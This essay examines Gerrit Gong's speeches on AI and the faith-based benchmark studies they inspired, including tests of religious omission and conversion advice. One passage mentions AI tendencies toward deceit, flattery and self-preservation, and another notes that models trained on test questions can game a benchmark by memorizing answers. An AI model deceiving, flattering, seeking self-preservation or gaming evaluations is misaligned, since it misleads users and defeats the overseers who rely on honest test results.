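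This defense preserves the economic prediction only by giving up most of the political one, and Shultz cared about both. In Paris he had treated economic freedom as inseparable from political freedom. He was more cautious in 1987, after visiting China and the Soviet Union. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretary of State’s Open Forum*, he said it remained to be seen how well either country could manage decentralization.

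By 1997, eight years after the killings in Beijing, Shultz was confident again. He said at a conference that no society hoping to join the modern world could operate a "closed, compartmentalized system". The Chinese government went on to run a system much like that, largely open for commerce but closed for politics. Wriston went further at the same conference, saying that technology now let citizens watch Big Brother and that electronic networks were spreading a "virus of freedom" for which there was no antidote.

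Both men expected cheap computing to help citizens more than the state. But a government can also use it to read messages, recognize faces and delete posts by the million. Shultz's short warning in Paris about repression turned out to describe China better than his main argument did.

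## What does Gong say about AI, and where does his earlier work show?

Gong has made much the same case about AI since the summer of 2025. In Istanbul that July, he asked religious leaders to act on three points: AI is not and cannot be God; people should deliberately use it as a tool for good; and the small group that builds it should not dictate its moral compass, his term for the moral principles that AI systems should reflect. He developed these points at summits in Rome in October 2025 and Athens in May 2026, and applied them to teaching in an address to BYU's faculty in August 2026. In September 2026, he argued in the magazine *Diplomatic Courier* that AI is not value-neutral.

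### A tool and not a god

Gong bases his first point partly on how companies make AI. He said in Istanbul that people supply the training data and that a system's ethical principles are "only those its creators consciously inject and align". He added that even superhuman reasoning has limits, and that neither God nor humanity consists only of reasoning. Most people who talk about "godlike AI" mean that it will be very powerful, so they could agree with all of this and still use the phrase. His point is more useful as advice to believers who might mistake a chatbot's answer for revelation.

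The word "consciously" is too strong, because models pick up habits that nobody chose. Three months later in Rome, Gong acknowledged that AI systems remain "black boxes", which fits the evidence better. He also worried about people who confide in chatbots for hours a day, and called this "soliloquy masquerading as dialogue".

Gong's advice on using AI is moderate. Nielson (2026) reports in *We can embrace this opportunity* that Gong told BYU's professors it was hard to ban AI from classrooms and still expect students to learn to use it. He wanted every class to have an AI policy, perhaps one as short as "Do your own work". He also thought it was too early to say that AI would soon bring easy abundance and leisure.

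### Who sets the moral compass?

Gong's third point is about power. He said in Rome that AI was concentrating information, capital and technology in a few hands, in a winner-take-all race. In a note he cited the economist Thomas Piketty's hypothesis that the return on capital tends to exceed the economy's growth rate, and he thought AI might widen that gap. For example, at a 5 percent return, reinvested capital grows about 2.7 times in twenty years, while an economy growing at 2 percent grows only about 1.5 times.

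In his Athens speech, *Faith, Moral Compass, and the Gift of Possibility*, Gong (2026) extended the distrust to governments, which he called "politically-motivated". He wanted religious, civic and technology leaders to shape AI's values together, but he didn't explain who would decide when they disagreed. He often points out that about three-quarters of people identify with a religion. That is a good reason to give religious people a say, but they don't share a single morality that a company could build into a model.

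In Athens he also proposed five design principles. AI should protect people's moral agency, have altruistic values, be transparent and leave humans able to pause before they act. Developers should curb AI's tendencies toward deceit, flattery and self-preservation.

In the September essay, Gong argued that values matter because every AI system reflects choices about what information to include, which sources to trust and what to do when human values conflict. Trying to make a model neutral doesn't avoid these choices, because someone has to decide what neutrality means. This seems right, since even a chatbot that gives both sides of every dispute needs some way to tell which questions have two sides. But it doesn't follow that religious values in particular belong in the model.

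### The Church's own rules

The Church's seven principles for its own use of AI cover spiritual connection, transparency, privacy and security, and accountability. Gong says he introduced them in April and May 2024, while a Church news release mentions an address to employees in March. He may have presented them more than once. None of these accounts says that he wrote them.

Deseret News (2026), a newspaper the Church owns, reported that Gong co-chairs the Correlation Executive Committee, which oversees an AI working group drawn from many Church departments. In November 2025 he said the Church would bar using AI to prepare talks for its general conferences and would not use it to create images of deity. According to Marianna Richardson's summary of a talk he gave that month, members may use AI for research, translation and editing, but not to replace their own spiritual preparation.

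### From proposal to consortium

In Istanbul, Gong proposed a "Faith Community AI Evaluation". Each faith would write training sets of material that it felt accurately portrayed its history, doctrines and moral principles. Testers would then run AI systems against agreed standards, publish the scores and repeat the process as the systems changed. Companies could also train their models on the material, but a model that has trained on the test questions can score well by memorizing the answers.

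By October he had partly addressed this, telling the Rome summit that some questions would stay secret to stop companies from gaming the test, but that its purposes and findings would be open. He now called it the Faith and Ethics AI Evaluation and listed seven criteria: faith-faithful, accurate and expert, child-appropriate, pluralism-aware, resistant to deluge, human-centered and multilingual. Deseret News (2025) explained that "deluge" refers to a high volume of search results that portray a faith inaccurately.

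Four religious universities took up the idea: BYU, Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). Some accounts say their Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) began in Rome, and others say Athens. In Rome, Gong said only that a technical team was "in conversation" with the universities. The consortium released its first studies in Athens on May 26, 2026.

### What the first tests found

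Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested whether AI models leave religion out of their advice. They asked 27 models 150 questions on matters such as grief, forgiveness and honesty. The questions didn't mention religion, and most came from real conversations with ChatGPT. Another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave credit to any answer that mentioned a religion, religious practice or religious leader. The average score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve earned credit.

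For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,125 Americans. Each person rated ten questions from 1 to 5 on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), people expected religion in answers about grief and loss 59 percent of the time, while the models mentioned it 16 percent of the time. For answers about family, parenting and forgiveness, the figures were 55 and 10 percent.

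This gap is so large partly because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 where people and models differed most. A fairer figure is the correlation across all 343, which was 0.257. Squaring it shows that people's expectations accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in what the models did. But the survey also introduced the questions as "ethical, moral or religious", which may have made people think of religion, and the typical rating was about 3, or "maybe".

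The scoring has problems too. One answer that Wingate and colleagues present as not mentioning religion recommends talking to a "spiritual advisor", which arguably deserved credit under their own rule. They also conclude that models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions than for practical troubles such as grief. That conclusion looks doubtful because their results by theme suggest the opposite. Grief was among the higher-scoring themes, while Deseret News (2026) reported a rate of just 3 percent for existential questions. The broader finding that models seldom mention religion unprompted looks sound.

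In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) studied the advice AI models give about religious conversion. They told each of twenty models that the user had always belonged to one religion and felt drawn to another, and asked for its thoughts. They tested all 182 ordered pairs of fourteen religious categories, including atheism and agnosticism, and collected 3,640 answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Its scores agreed closely with those of six human raters on a sample of 28.

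For each religion, let *J* be a model's average score when the user wants to join and *L* its average when the user wants to leave. If *J* is 5 and *L* is 3, the model favors that religion by 2 points. The researchers measured a model's overall asymmetry by averaging the size of this difference, |*J* − *L*|, over all fourteen categories. A model that encouraged all conversions equally, or discouraged them all equally, would score zero.

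Every model showed some asymmetry. On average they favored Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and were least favorable to Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave the Jehovah's Witnesses were 58 percent higher than for Catholicism, and the odds that it would encourage joining were 67 percent lower. Grok 4.20 had the greatest asymmetry, though it was among the best performers in the first study, where it mentioned religion often.

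News reports called these results bias, but Israelsen and colleagues were more careful. Some religions don't readily accept converts, and some demand more of their members. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about failed prophecies and the psychological cost of leaving. If that warning is accurate, removing it to treat every faith the same would make the advice worse. The consortium wants AI to be accurate and fair to every faith, but it will sometimes have to choose between the two.

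The consortium also counted earlier papers on bias in language models. Gong said in Athens that fewer than 0.2 percent of some 12,000 papers had religion as their main topic, while Deseret News reported 0.02 percent of more than 12,800. The newspaper's figure would mean two papers at most, but Wingate and colleagues cite at least three, so Gong's figure is more likely to be right.

A fourth project, CEFE-AI (2026), comes closest to what he proposed in Istanbul. It tested models on 1,300 questions about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine, and found that newer versions didn't always score higher than older ones.

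### Would faiths be grading their own portrayal?

One objection to the Istanbul plan is that each faith would write the answers it wanted to hear. A church is the best authority on what it teaches, but it has a stake in how its own past is described. A model might score lower for giving a historian's account of an embarrassing episode.

Gong replies that the evaluation is pluralistic. He said in Rome that it does not favor one tradition over another or belief over nonbelief, and that it does not judge between their claims. According to Wadsworth (2026) in *AI and Benchmarks*, David Wingate, the BYU computer scientist who leads the research, has argued that traditions should speak for themselves rather than have outsiders represent them.

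This answers only part of the objection. Involving several faiths makes it harder for one to favor itself over the others, but each could still judge itself too kindly. Former members, historians and atheists would also need a say. The omission and conversion studies largely avoid this problem because neither uses an answer key written by a church. The accuracy test is more vulnerable to it, and so far it covers the church that Gong helps lead. CEFE-AI has asked other faiths to contribute questions, and Gong says it is trying to add universities in the Middle East, India and East Asia.

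He also promised that the evaluation would be financially independent. The Simmons Research Endowment and the B. H. Roberts Foundation funded the omission study, and the foundation's executive director, Josh Coates, is an author of both papers. Ten of the omission study's sixteen authors and five of the conversion study's six were from BYU. The work may be independent of AI companies, but it is less clearly independent of Gong's church.

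Michael Graham, who runs a separate Christian benchmark, has a different complaint about pluralism. He said chatbots often give each tradition only 75 to 125 words, which creates an "illusion of religious literacy". He would draw most of the answer from the tradition in question and make other perspectives available on request. *FaithfulBench* (2026) instead tests whether AI advice upholds a user's professed faith.

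### Links to his earlier work

The strongest links between Gong's earlier work and his comments on AI are those he states himself. He mentioned the Shultz assignment in both Istanbul and Rome. In the *Diplomatic Courier* essay, he also said he had studied the information age as a young scholar. That claim is harder to match to his earlier work, since his main work from those years was on the standard of "civilization".

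These statements show that he sees a connection, but he says little in them about what he learned. In Istanbul he mentioned the assignment in a paragraph of background, alongside his father's physics book. He makes even less use of his later work at CSIS. In Athens he mentioned Henry Kissinger, his old CSIS colleague, to tell a joke about a zoo that kept a lion and a lamb together by supplying a new lamb every day. His point was that AI news arrives just as regularly.

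Some of his wording also recalls his background in international relations. He suggested in Athens that AI could learn values from the rules of war, peace treaties and "confidence building measures", a term from arms control. In a note he discussed the treaty between Egypt and the Hittites after the Battle of Kadesh. But his list also included scripture, Nobel Prize speeches and *Cinderella*.

A note to the Istanbul speech describes human identity partly in terms of "what we choose to remember and what we choose to forget", which is close to the title of his CSIS book *Remembering and Forgetting*. But it also refers to things "as they are, as they have been, and will be", which resembles a definition of truth in Latter-day Saint scripture. The passage could draw on both. His division of history into agricultural, industrial and information ages is even weaker evidence of his earlier work's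 influence, because so many writers have used it.

Gong's 1984 book described a few powerful states setting a standard for everyone else, and he now objects to a few companies doing something similar, though he doesn't draw this parallel in the three summit speeches. One interpretation is that the evaluation answers the question he left open in that book about how to spread common norms without overriding other cultures. But the cases differ, since nineteenth-century governments backed their standard with warships, and many people without his background also worry about the power of AI companies.

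College accreditation may also have been a model for the evaluation Gong proposed in Istanbul. At BYU he oversaw a long self-study that outside reviewers then checked, and the evaluation also starts with faith communities describing themselves. He listed his accreditation work in a biographical note in Istanbul but didn't connect it to the proposal. If accreditation was his model, he left out a useful step, since his plan doesn't provide for outside scholars to check what each faith writes.

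### "Neutral" in 1986 and 2026

Shultz's remark that information is neutral was about how people use it, so it does little to undermine Gong's essay. The same list of funeral customs can help a mourner, a historian or a swindler. But a chatbot's answer to a grieving person puts some things first and leaves others out. It may recommend only a therapist, even if the chatbot was trained on a great deal of writing about prayer. Gong's argument applies to that selection, so it would hold even if every fact in the answer were neutral.

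Gong and Shultz disagree somewhat. Gong's view that AI carries values covers the choice of what information goes into a system, and a collection of facts can be slanted before any machine ranks them. But he partly agrees with Shultz when he calls AI a tool that people can use for good. The two positions are compatible, since a tool with a built-in slant can still be useful. However, calling AI a tool makes its users responsible for what they do with it, while saying that it carries values makes its developers responsible too.

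Gong has moved much further from the address on the question of power. He said in Athens that AI was centralizing power and undermining the "sovereignty of individuals, companies and countries". Even if the assignment shaped his thinking, he didn't keep Shultz's optimism that information technology would favor free individuals.

### Church teaching and the Vatican

Latter-day Saint teaching is enough to explain several of Gong's claims, without reference to his career. It defines moral agency as the God-given capacity to choose between good and evil and be accountable for the choice. Protecting moral agency was the first of his design principles in Athens, and he repeated the point to BYU's faculty. Another apostle, David A. Bednar, had already made it the theme of a talk on AI in November 2024, almost nine months before Gong spoke in Istanbul, according to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day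 Saints' *An Apostolic Invitation* (2024). The doctrine fits Gong's insistence that AI must not replace revelation or personal effort. It does less to explain his views on digital sovereignty or how to test a language model.

Gong may have taken the language of neutrality from the Vatican. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, also calls the technology "not neutral". It came out on May 25, 2026, the day before Gong cited it in Athens and almost four months before his essay. The word doesn't appear in the main text of his three summit speeches. He could also have picked up the idea in Rome from another speaker, Father Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser who argues that algorithms are not neutral.

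Gong's 2025 remarks may reflect *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence from January 2025, which he cited in both Istanbul and Rome. They can't reflect the encyclical, which came later. Church News found broad agreement between the encyclical and Gong's Athens speech, but described his message as more operational because he called for continual testing of AI models.

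He also draws on the AI industry. In Athens he said that AI needs "reasons—not only rules," and the accompanying note cites an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the constitution the company wrote for its model Claude.
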